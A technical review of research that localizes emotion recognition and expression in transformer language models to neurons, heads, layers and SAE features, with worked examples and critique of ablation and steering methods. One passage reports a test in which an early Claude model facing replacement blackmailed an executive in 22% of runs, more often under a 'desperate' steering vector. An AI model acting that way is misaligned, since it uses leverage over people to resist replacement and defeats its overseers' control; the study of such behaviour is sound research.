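# Localizing emotion-related computation to sparse sets of components in transformer language models

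## Components, emotion tasks and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each with many small parts working in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those parts compute. Some report that a small share of a model's parts drives how it recognizes emotion in a text or how it writes in an emotional tone. Chenxi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, call the sets they found "emotion circuits". Others place the computation in particular layers or in single neurons. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) places it in directions that run through the whole model. None of this work depends on whether a model feels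 anything.

### The residual stream and what the parts add to it

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Most later work follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) in treating the residual stream as the channel through which all the parts of the model pass information to each other.

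A layer has two halves, or sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of a number of attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward network) consists of neurons. If $x_l$ is the stream that enters layer $l$, the layer updates it in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_{l,h}(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\tilde{x}_l)$$

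Real models also rescale the stream before each sublayer, which these equations leave out, as most interpretability papers do. Applying the two steps repeatedly shows that the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP so far, a result that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the model's scores for the next token (the logits). The model computes these scores by multiplying the final stream by a matrix, so each head and each MLP adds its own term to the score of "angry", or of any other word. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of an emotional response came from one head.

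Each term in the sum depends on the stream, which already contains the earlier terms. If a researcher removes a head in layer 3, the outputs of layers 4 and up also change. A component therefore has a direct effect on the result and an indirect effect through the components downstream of it.

Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately. The relevant kinds differ in how they "write" to the residual stream (add a vector to it).

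An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier token positions, forms a weighted sum of the streams at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. The word "funeral" thirty tokens back can influence the stream at the last token only through one or more heads.

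An MLP neuron works at a single position. Neuron $u$ computes one number from the stream, its activation $n_u$, and adds $n_u w_u$, where $w_u$ is an output vector that training has fixed. So a neuron can only ever push the stream along one line, and what varies from text to text is how far. (Many recent models compute the activation as a product of two terms, which changes where the number comes from and nothing else in this description.)

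Learned features are a stranger case. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, with the original model frozen, to recover those directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard form:

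$$a = \sigma(x W_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = a W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the stream $x$, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the entries of $a$ are the feature activations. Training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at or near zero. Feature $j$ contributes $a_j f_j$ to the reconstruction, where $f_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{dec}$. The feature is not part of the original model and writes nothing to the stream in an ordinary run. To intervene on it, a researcher changes $a_j$ and adds the difference, times $f_j$, back to the stream. The reconstruction is never perfect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate in later layers.

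### Three things called emotion processing

Papers about emotion in language models measure quite different behaviours, and it's easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

Emotion recognition is naming the emotion that a text implies. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied it in ten models. They used 6,800 short accounts of personal experiences, whose writers had picked the emotion they felt from 13 listed options. Their prompt makes the emotion's name the natural next token, and the model's answer is whichever of the listed names gets the highest logit. They analysed only the texts on which the model and the human label agreed, at least 2,700 for each model, so their findings describe how the models reach correct answers.

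Recognizing emotion in text may itself involve separate mechanisms. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports one in early layers that detects whether a text is emotional at all, and another in middle and late layers that classifies it as one of eight emotions. Only the classification depended on model size.

Emotion expression is writing in an emotional tone. Chenxi Wang and colleagues wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without explicit emotion words, and instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to always reply with one of six emotions, such as anger or sadness. The same successful product launch gets an angry reply in one run and a fearful one in another. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion. The model writing the reply does not need to recognize an emotion in the event, because the instruction supplies it. Wang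 and colleagues point out that earlier studies examined how models recognize emotion but did not explain how they express it.

In a third case, a representation of an emotion shapes behaviour that need not sound emotional. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a vector for each of 171 emotion words from the model's activations on short stories, then added these vectors to the residual stream. When they asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, adding the "blissful" vector on the words for an activity raised its preference rating by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also tested the model as an email assistant that is about to be replaced and holds compromising information about an executive. Without intervention,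 an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate across such scenarios, and adding "calm" lowered it. In one transcript where the "desperate" vector was highly active, the blackmail email was careful and businesslike, so a study that scored only emotional tone would have missed the effect.

Components found for one of these tasks may not help with another. To reply calmly to a panicked user, a model has to detect fear and produce calm text within a few tokens, and a component that helps with the first could be useless for the second. Sofroniew and colleagues tested a similar case with eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a fitting reply. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). Vectors for the current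 speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other party's emotion.

In the same experiments, however, the vector for the user's emotion during the user's turn closely resembled the vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, so reading and writing share at least some of the representation. Researchers need to measure how much the tasks share in each model before they can count a result about recognition as a replication of a result about expression.

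### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes $\hat{y} = W^\top x + b$, which gives one score per emotion. Researchers use its accuracy on unseen texts to find where in the model the emotion is readable. Tak and colleagues trained probes at every layer and found that accuracy levels off around the middle of the model. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, it stops improving after layer 10.

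A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The later layers might not use the direction that the probe relies on. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality". The same caution applies to neurons that respond to emotional text. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the idea of an emotion neuron to work from 2018 and takes it to mean a neuron that responds selectively to specific emotions, which is also a correlation.

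To learn whether the model uses a component, one has to change the component and see what happens. Ablation removes its contribution, and the question is whether the behaviour depends on it. There are several ways to remove something, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare:

- Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and the model may never have met it in training, so a drop in performance may only show that the model is in an unfamiliar state.
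- Mean ablation substitutes the average over many inputs. This keeps whatever the component does on every text and removes what is particular to this one. The average can still be unnatural: if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, where no real activation ever falls.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on some other single input, which is at least a value that the model really produces.

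Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether that activation carries the information that makes the two runs differ. A researcher usually runs the model on a clean input that produces the behaviour, then on a corrupt input that doesn't, and then a third time with one activation swapped. Copying from the corrupt run into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and is the same operation as resample ablation. Copying from the clean run into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient, at least to some degree, to restore the behaviour.

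Tak and colleagues followed up on their probes with patching. They copied the last-token activations from a text with one emotion, over a window of five layers, into the run on a text with a different emotion, and counted how often the model's answer switched. For the attention sublayers of Llama 3.2 1B, the switch succeeded around layers 9 to 11 and mostly failed elsewhere, a sharper result than the probes had given. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between two logits, such as "anger" minus "sadness", because a component that raises the logits of all emotion words equally does not change this difference.

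Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on texts with the target property minus the average on texts without it. Chenxi Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction from the prompt, steered layers 11 to 20 with emotion vectors, and got the intended tone in 91.22% of replies on a separate test set. Steering is a good test of whether adding a vector is enough to change the output, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism when it writes an angry reply on its own.

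### A worked example

Suppose that the residual stream has only three dimensions, and that an earlier analysis has produced an emotion direction for anger, $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. An emotion direction is a vector along which activations differ when one emotion rather than others is involved, and this one has length 1. The model reads an angry text. At the last token, four things add up to the stream:

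- the token's starting vector, $(1, 0, 2)$
- one attention head, which writes $(1, 0.5, 0)$
- neuron A, with output vector $(1, 1, -1)$ and activation 2, which writes $(2, 2, -2)$
- neuron B, with output vector $(0, -0.5, 3)$ and activation 1, which writes $(0, -0.5, 3)$

The total is $(4, 2, 3)$. The projection score measures how far this vector extends along the anger direction, and is the dot product $4 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0 = 4.0$. Because the stream is a sum, the score can be split by contributor, with 0.6 from the starting vector, 1.0 from the head, 2.8 from neuron A and −0.4 from neuron B. Neuron B writes a vector almost as long as neuron A's but hardly affects the score, because most of its vector lies in the third dimension, where the anger direction is zero.

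Suppose we intervene on neuron A, whose activation averages 1.5 over a large collection of texts and is 0.5 on one calm text.

| Value given to neuron A | Activation | Stream | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own (no intervention) | 2 | (4, 2, 3) | 4.0 |
| Zero | 0 | (2, 0, 5) | 1.2 |
| Its average over many texts | 1.5 | (3.5, 1.5, 3.5) | 3.3 |
| Its value on the calm text | 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 4.5) | 1.9 |

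Zeroing neuron A causes a drop of 2.8 points, while replacing its value with its average causes a drop of 0.7. The figures differ because most of the neuron's contribution is present on any text, angry or not, and only the 0.7 reflects how this text differs from the average. Patching in the value from the calm text causes a drop of 2.1, which is the part of the difference between the two texts that passes through neuron A. A large drop after zero ablation may therefore be much less specific to emotion than it seems.

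The drop of 2.8 was also predictable without running anything, because it equals neuron A's activation, 2, times the dot product of its output vector with $v$, which is 1.4. Chenxi Wang and colleagues rank neurons by this product, so ablating the top-ranked neurons is guaranteed to lower the score in that same layer. The effects on later layers and on the text that the model writes are more informative.

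Later layers can partly offset the effect of zeroing a neuron. For example, the next layer might contain a neuron C that is inactive when the second coordinate of the stream is 1 or more, has activation 1 when that coordinate is 0, and writes $2v$ for each unit of activation. In the original run, the coordinate is 2 and neuron C is inactive. When neuron A is zeroed, the coordinate is 0, so neuron C activates and raises the score from 1.2 to 3.2. Someone who measured only after the second layer would see a fall of 0.8 and might conclude that neuron A hardly matters.

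### What "sparse" means

Papers usually describe emotion circuits as "sparse", meaning that they contain a small share of the available components. But they often give only the number of components in the circuit, without the total needed to calculate that share.

Chenxi Wang and colleagues set the size of each emotion's circuit at ten times the number of sublayers. Their main model, Llama-3.2-3B, has 28 layers and so 56 sublayers, which gives 560 components. The method selects attention heads and MLP neurons, so the circuit's sparsity should be measured against their totals, not the model's three billion parameters. Each layer has 24 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 672 heads and 229,376 neurons. If the 560 components were split evenly between the two types, the circuit would be extremely sparse in neurons (280, or about 0.12%) but hardly sparse in heads (280, or about 42%). The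 actual split is uneven, because every sublayer gets a minimum number of components and the rest go to the sublayers with the most influence on the final emotion score.

The total number of components also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random picks of ten heads from a layer of 24 share about four on average, while two random picks of ten neurons from 8,192 share one only about once in eighty tries. So the circuits for anger and fear could have many heads in common by chance, but even a modest overlap in neurons would be very unlikely by chance.

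With SAE features, the total depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. Zhang and colleagues put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the width of the stream. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, that is about 65,000 to 524,000 features at a single layer. The same fifty emotion features would be 0.08% of the smaller dictionary and 0.01% of the larger, even though the model is unchanged. Only a small part of either dictionary is active on a given text, so the number of active features could also serve as the total. A small share of any of these totals does not show how much of the behaviour the set accounts for.

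Suppose a study has chosen one task, intervened in a sensible way, compared its components with similar ones picked at random, and stated the totals. It has then found a localized set, which consists of components whose manipulation changes an emotion measure more than the manipulation of comparable controls does. In the toy model, that set might be neuron A alone. Knowing this, we still couldn't say what in the text brought its activation to 2 rather than 0.5, whether the head was involved, or which later parts of the model respond to what neuron A writes. A list of influential components doesn't by itself explain how the model computes. A circuit also includes the connections between components, and it has its own formal criteria.

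## The case that a few neurons and heads form emotion circuits

Chenxi Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the most developed claim of this kind. They argue that a few hundred neurons and attention heads, spread over all the layers of a model, produce the emotional tone of its replies, and that adjusting those components is enough to set the tone at will. They find a direction for each emotion, rank the components in every layer by how far they push along it, check the ranking by intervention, and merge the per-layer lists into one set per emotion.

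### Six emotions from the same events

The 480 event descriptions make up a dataset called SEV (Scenario-Event with Valence). GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 neutral first-person scenarios for each of eight everyday domains, such as work, health and travel, with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each scenario. In one example, someone hands in a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes the milestones, or wants it redone. Wang and colleagues made a second set of 480 in the same way for testing. They call it out-of-domain, but that label seems too strong because the same model wrote it from the same templates.

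The researchers set the emotion in the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message: "Always reply in {emotion}. Keep the reply to at most two sentences." They filled the slot with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The inputs for each event's six runs therefore differ only in the emotion's name, so a component could be responding to that word rather than to the emotion itself. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct replied in the right tone in 98.85% of the runs on SEV, and the researchers analyzed only those runs. They also repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with more than twice as many parameters.

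The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its reply, at two points in every layer (after the attention sublayer and after the MLP). That token is the same in all six runs, so the streams start out identical, and only attention heads can bring in information about the emotion from the instruction. From layer 9 on, the runs form visible clusters by emotion. By layer 12, anger lies close to disgust, and sadness close to fear.

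### Emotion directions by subtraction

Much of each recorded vector has to do with the event and not with the emotion. Let $h_{g,e}$ be the vector for event $g$ in the run with emotion $e$. Wang and colleagues subtract the average of the six runs on the same event:

$$d_{g,e} = h_{g,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} h_{g,e'}$$

Suppose the vector is the sum of a part $a_g$ that depends only on the event and a part $b_e$ that depends only on the emotion. The average of the six runs is then $a_g + \bar{b}$, and subtracting it leaves $b_e - \bar{b}$, which doesn't depend on the event. Real activations won't split so neatly, because anger about a cancelled train may differ from anger at a doctor. The researchers therefore average $d_{g,e}$ over all events to reduce the event-specific differences that remain. They then subtract the mean of the six averages from each one and scale the result to length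 1, which gives the emotion direction $v_e$. They do this at both recording points in all 28 layers, so every emotion has 56 directions.

The baseline in this procedure is the average of six emotional runs, so the anger direction captures what distinguishes anger from the other five emotions. Subtracting the baseline removes what all six runs share, including the event and any general shift from a polite assistant to an upset or excited speaker. Components responsible for that shift would be hard to find this way, even if they were important.

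Wang and colleagues checked these directions with the steering test described earlier. In each of layers 11 to 20, they changed the stream at the last token of the user's message:

$$h \leftarrow h + 8\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)\,v_e$$

RMS is the root mean square of the stream's entries. Llama's stream has 3,072 entries, so each added vector is about 14% as long as the stream. The directions came from SEV and the 91.22% success rate came from the test events, so the directions also work on new text, at least of the same kind.

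### Scoring neurons and heads

Wang and colleagues score a neuron as in the earlier worked example, by its activation times its alignment with the emotion direction, and average this over the successful runs for that emotion. Here are two invented neurons, D and E, scored for anger:

| | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the anger direction | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average activation in angry runs | 3.0 | 1.5 |
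| Average activation in runs with each other emotion | 2.94 | 0.3 |
| Score for anger (alignment × activation in angry runs) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Activation in angry runs minus the average over all six emotions | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Neuron D ranks first, even though it is almost as active when the model is about to reply happily or fearfully. Neuron E accounts for far more of the difference between angry replies and others, but it ranks lower because the score uses only the activation in angry runs. The ranking can therefore include neurons that push towards anger all the time. The last row of the table is relevant to the amplification test below.

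Wang and colleagues score attention heads by zeroing one at a time and measuring how far the projection score falls where that layer's attention output joins the residual stream. If the score is 4.0 with the head and 3.1 without it, the head's importance is 0.9. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer add up, this fall always equals the dot product of the head's own output with the emotion direction. The head and neuron scores therefore both measure a component's immediate contribution along that direction, although Wang and colleagues present the head score as a causal test, in contrast to the arithmetic used for neurons.

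### Removing and amplifying the top-ranked components

The next experiments are more informative because they change components in every layer at once and let the effects spread. On the test events, with the emotion instruction in place, the researchers zeroed the top $k$ neurons of each layer at the last token, raising $k$ in steps from 2 to 128, and added up the change in projection score over all layers. In Llama, the score dropped steeply at two and four neurons per layer, then levelled off for larger $k$. Four per layer is 112 neurons out of 229,376. Zeroing between one and eight heads per layer gave a similar curve.

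To test whether these drops came only from the number of components removed, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen components in each layer and averaged the results over ten random draws. Zeroing random components had almost no effect in Llama.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, amplification. They removed the emotion instruction and raised each top-ranked neuron's activation by the amount its activation under one emotion exceeds its average over all six. For the invented neurons, this adds 0.05 to D and 1.0 to E, which partly corrects for the weakness in the ranking. They did the same for heads. The emotion score rose quickly with the first few components and then flattened, while amplifying random components again did very little. Wang and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked components are both necessary and sufficient for emotional expression, but these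 experiments measured the projection score, not the text.

For Qwen, the figures are less tidy:

| Zeroed in each layer of Qwen | Fall in emotion score, lowest to highest of the six emotions | Fall with random components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 71 to 200 | 0.3 |
| 4 neurons | 131 to 260 | 0.4 |
| 32 neurons | 387 to 523 | 3 |
| 128 neurons | 549 to 674 | 10 |
| 512 neurons | 740 to 839 | 42 |
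| 1 head | 62 to 153 | 129 |
| 4 heads | 241 to 355 | 210 |
| 8 heads | 434 to 562 | 323 |

The neurons still have a much larger effect than random ones, but the early plateau is mostly gone. Four neurons per layer produce only 18% to 33% of the drop in score that 512 produce, and the score keeps falling each time the number of neurons doubles. A few neurons in Qwen have an outsized effect, but the many neurons with smaller effects contribute more in total.

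The evidence for heads is weaker. For five of the six emotions, zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score more than zeroing the top-ranked head did. With eight heads, zeroing the chosen ones lowered the score by between a third and three-quarters more than zeroing random ones, a much smaller gap than for neurons. Amplification separated the heads better, with the best head per layer raising the score by 17 to 112 points and a random one by about 1.

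### From per-layer lists to one set

So far, every layer has its own ranking, and nothing determines how many components each should supply. Wang and colleagues settle this by measuring how much a push at each of the 56 sublayers affects the end of the computation. The emotion directions hardly change in the later layers, where the cosine similarity between one sublayer's direction and another's is typically above 0.90. The researchers therefore average the directions from layers 21 to 25 into a single reference direction $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each emotion. Then they take one sublayer at a time, add a small push along its own emotion direction, let the model run on, and compute

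$$I = \frac{(h'_{\mathrm{final}} - h_{\mathrm{final}}) \cdot v_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\alpha\sigma}$$

The numerator is how far the final stream moved along the reference direction. The denominator is the length of the push, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of that sublayer's output and $\alpha$ is a small factor. If later layers only passed the push along, $I$ would equal the cosine between the local direction and the reference direction, which is at most 1. A higher value means later layers amplify the push. Because $I$ measures sensitivity, a sublayer could get a high value while adding very little emotion-related signal to the stream in an ordinary run.

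The researchers use these values to divide each emotion's budget of 560 components among the sublayers. Each sublayer gets a fixed minimum, and the rest are allocated in proportion to $I$. If the minimum were four, for example, it would take up 224 of the 560 places, and a sublayer with 5% of the total importance would get four components plus about 17 of the remaining 336. They justify the minimum by pointing out that attention heads keep reading the streams of earlier tokens while the model writes, so emotional cues in low layers can still influence the reply. Each sublayer's places go to its top-ranked neurons or heads.

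The resulting sets of neurons overlap little between emotions (0.056 on average), while the sets of heads overlap much more (0.454). Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that MLP neurons are specific to each emotion while several emotions share attention pathways, but chance alone would produce much more overlap among heads than among neurons.

### Control over the text

In the final test, the researchers gave no emotion instruction, added the activation differences from the amplification test to the 560 components, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the tone of the model's replies to the test events. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended tone.

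| | Llama, prompting | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, prompting | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
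| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| All six | 98.96 | 91.22 | 99.65 | 91.67 | 32.5 | 66.18 |

On Llama, only ten of 2,880 replies missed the intended tone, nine of them for anger. Prompting missed about 30, but that difference is too small to mean much when another language model judges the replies. It is impressive that changes to 560 components could replace the instruction altogether. The replies also included exclamations such as "Whoa?!", which the researchers take as a sign that the model generates the emotion internally and isn't merely complying with a request.

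The circuit method's advantage over steering comes largely from surprise, which accounts for 155 of the 253 steering failures. Without surprise, steering would succeed about 96% of the time. The two methods also differ in more than sparsity, since steering pushes along one direction in ten layers and the circuit method changes components in all 28. Wang and colleagues did not run the text test with the same kind of additions to 560 random components.

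The results on Qwen fit this view less well. Steering worked for happiness and surprise but failed almost completely for the four negative emotions. The paper suggests that safety training may have made the model resist negative tones. That may partly explain the failures, but it doesn't explain why the circuit method reached 100% for disgust and only 18.3% for anger. The circuit method also needed twice the strength it had on Llama, and its average of 66.18% was double that of steering but far below what a one-line instruction achieves.

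Success on Qwen also depended on the event. The success rate for anger was 7.5% in replies to good outcomes and 39.4% in replies to bad ones. For sadness, the rates were 31.9% and 95.6%, while for happiness they fell from 100% to 60%. Wang and colleagues set out to find a mechanism that worked regardless of context, and such a mechanism should not show these differences. In their plain-language summary for ICML, they claim over 99% accuracy only for Llama.

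### Tracing heads back to neurons

Wang and colleagues' method puts a neuron and a head in the same set because each pushes along an emotion direction, whether or not one influences the other. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers and takes images as well as text.

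The researchers collected pictures with a clear emotion and had an image editor make a neutral version of each, removing smiles, tears and other signs of feeling but keeping the rest of the scene. The model then continued a bland sentence, such as one about finding a piece of paper in a pocket. It wrote about relief and gratitude when shown a happy picture, and about loneliness when shown a sad one. The prompt asked for a continuation "with emotion" but didn't say which emotion, so a component can't be selected just for responding to a word like "anger" in the instruction.

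Subtracting the activations for the neutral twin from those for the emotional picture gives an emotion direction for each layer. Adding these directions back, one layer at a time, changed the emotion of the output mainly in layers 16 to 22, and most of all in layer 19. To find the heads behind this, the researchers ran the model on the neutral picture, copied in one head's activation from the emotional run, and measured how far the attention output at layer 19 turned towards the emotion direction $S$:

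$$R = \frac{\cos(\text{patched}, S) - \cos(\text{neutral}, S)}{\cos(\text{emotional}, S) - \cos(\text{neutral}, S)}$$

If the cosine is 0.10 with the neutral picture, 0.50 with the emotional one and 0.22 after patching, the head restores 30% of the difference. Unlike the head score of Wang and colleagues, $R$ measures an effect on a later layer and counts only the part that differs between the two pictures.

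The researchers traced the important heads back to neurons through the heads' keys. An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best. For each important head, the researchers found the token that mattered most to it. They then used gradients to estimate how a small change in each earlier neuron would alter that token's key and, through the key, $R$. A neuron's score is this gradient times the difference in its activation between the two pictures. Selecting neurons by their estimated effect on a particular head gives at least some evidence that the two are connected.

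A gradient is only a linear estimate, so it can be wrong when the difference between the two runs is large. Following the keys finds the neurons that affect which positions a head attends to, but misses those that only affect what it copies from those positions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues used these traces, along with patching of whole groups of tokens, to describe three stages they call "Adapt-Aggregate-Execute". In layers 0 to 7, the model converts the image into a form that its language layers can use. In layers 8 to 18, the tokens of the user's request gather emotional cues from the picture. From layer 19 on, the last token becomes the main influence on the wording. Middle-layer neurons tended to correspond to causes of an emotion, such as "killing", and later ones to the emotion itself, such as "angry".

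How many heads the emotions shared also changed with depth. Few of the heads that mattered at layer 19 were important for all four emotions studied, though the negative emotions shared some. At the last layer, mostly the same heads mattered for every emotion. A single overlap figure for a whole model, like the 0.454 in Llama, could hide this difference between layers.

Removing the selected heads damaged the model's handling of anger, while removing random heads had little effect. As a practical test, the researchers strengthened the selected heads and neurons, which raised the average score on nine emotion-recognition datasets from 58.1% to 64.8%. Part of this gain may depend little on which components are strengthened. On a set of film and television clips, strengthening the top ten heads for each emotion raised the score from 53.9% to 59.1%, and strengthening the same number of random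 heads raised it to 56.4%, a gain nearly half as large.

### Sparse sets for speech and for recognition

None of these results shows what share of the model's emotional response passes through the chosen set. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, measured that share in IndexTTS2, a system in which a language model produces speech tokens that a decoder turns into sound. Users set the emotion with a reference recording. For each of three emotions, they selected 23 to 27 components, about 5% of those considered, where a component is a head or an entire MLP sublayer. Copying these components from the emotional run restored 74% to 88% of the shift in an internal emotion score on synthesis cases not used in the selection. Random sets of the same size and mix restored less, but still 28% to 42%.

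In the same experiments, Du and colleagues steered the model along its emotion direction until the internal score had moved at least as far as it did with the selected components. The pitch of the resulting speech changed only 17% to 27% as much. Two interventions can therefore move a projection score equally and have very different effects on the output. This is a reason for caution about the ablation results of Wang and colleagues, which consist entirely of projection scores.

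*Emotion is not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller sets of heads for emotion recognition. Tang and colleagues patched heads between sentences such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same sentence with "rotten", and kept the candidates that attend most to content words in dialogue. This left 4 heads in Gemma 3 4B, 10 in Qwen3 4B and 20 in Llama 3 8B. Strengthening these heads' attention to the words they already attended to most improved recognition on two benchmarks by 2.3 to 7.7 points of macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all emotions equally). Random heads from the same layers gave no such benefit, and adding lower-ranked heads made the results worse. Tang and colleagues describe the circuits found by Wang and colleagues as a finding about generating emotion, so neither result replicates the other.

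### Why the authors say "circuit"

Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a set of components that work together across layers. They write, "Emotions in LLMs emerge not from isolated components but through cross-layer propagation", and describe the set as a backbone that integrates emotional signals across the residual stream. In their summary for ICML, they say the open question is which components produce emotional signals and "how they cooperate to give rise to emotional expression". They contrast their approach with earlier searches for emotion neurons, in which masking the neurons had inconsistent or trivial effects. They call the set a circuit because its parts come from every layer, the number of components taken from each sublayer reflects that sublayer's influence on the final state, and adjusting the whole set controls the text. They did not test whether individual neurons in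 the set affect individual heads.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues use the term "circuit" because they trace the flow of information from neurons through heads to the output. Du and colleagues more cautiously call their result a "component-level circuit" and state that it does not list every connection inside the model.

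## The case that emotion inference is localized to layers

Tak and colleagues argue that a language model infers the emotion in a text within a few consecutive layers near the middle of the network. This claim is coarser than those in the circuit papers because it doesn't identify particular heads or neurons. A claim about whole sublayers is easier to test on many models, and they tested it on ten, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 16 to 42 layers.

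### Naming the emotion in a personal story

The personal accounts in the study come from the crowd-enVENT dataset. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labeled fear. The other labels are joy, surprise, trust, relief, boredom, sadness, guilt, shame, disgust, anger and neutral. People who read someone else's description pick the writer's label only about half the time, and the models do so about 40% of the time or slightly more.

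Restricting the analysis to texts that the model labels correctly excludes more than half the data for some models. This restriction is reasonable because patching can only transfer an answer that the model has. But the texts it keeps are probably the ones whose emotion is easiest to name, and the models may handle ambiguous stories differently.

In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the attention sublayers worked around layers 9 to 11, and patching the MLP sublayers worked slightly later. Tak and colleagues infer that attention heads in these layers bring emotional information from the story to the last token, and that the MLPs then process it. Patching the whole residual stream had no effect in the early layers and worked well from about layer 10 to the end. Success in the late layers is weak evidence of where the inference happens, because the stream already contains the answer by then. The layer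 where patching starts to work is more informative, and it was near the middle in all ten models.

The researchers also knocked out activations by setting them to zero or replacing them with random vectors of the same length. When they knocked out three layers at a time, Llama's accuracy fell most for layers 9 to 11. When they knocked out one layer at a time, removing the attention output of layer 10 caused a clear drop. Removing attention after layer 10 made little difference, even at every token position. This is good evidence that the model has gathered the information required for the task by that layer.

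As a control, they kept the prompt format but asked the model for the first word of each text. Patching then worked best around the final layers, so the middle layers aren't simply where any answer reaches the last token. But copying a word doesn't require understanding the text, and a model might use the same middle layers to name the text's topic or setting. Asking for one of those would better test whether the layers are specific to emotion.

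Tak and colleagues also connected these layers to appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how a person judges an event, for example as pleasant or as someone else's doing. They trained probes for the writers' own ratings of such judgments, removed from each probe's direction whatever it shared with the others, and added the result to the residual stream. At layer 9, adding pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride, and adding another person's responsibility produced more anger. Raising pleasantness while lowering the other person's responsibility replaced joy with pride. The same additions gave implausible results in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The middle layers therefore respond to the judgments behind an emotion as well as to its name, which is hard to explain if they only copy a finished label.

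### What a five-layer window can locate

Five layers are 12% of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B but 31% of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Llama has 32 attention heads in each layer, so a five-layer patch replaces the output of 160 of its 512 heads. Patching this many layers at once can rule out the first and last few layers, but it can't identify the heads responsible or easily separate layer 9 from layer 10.

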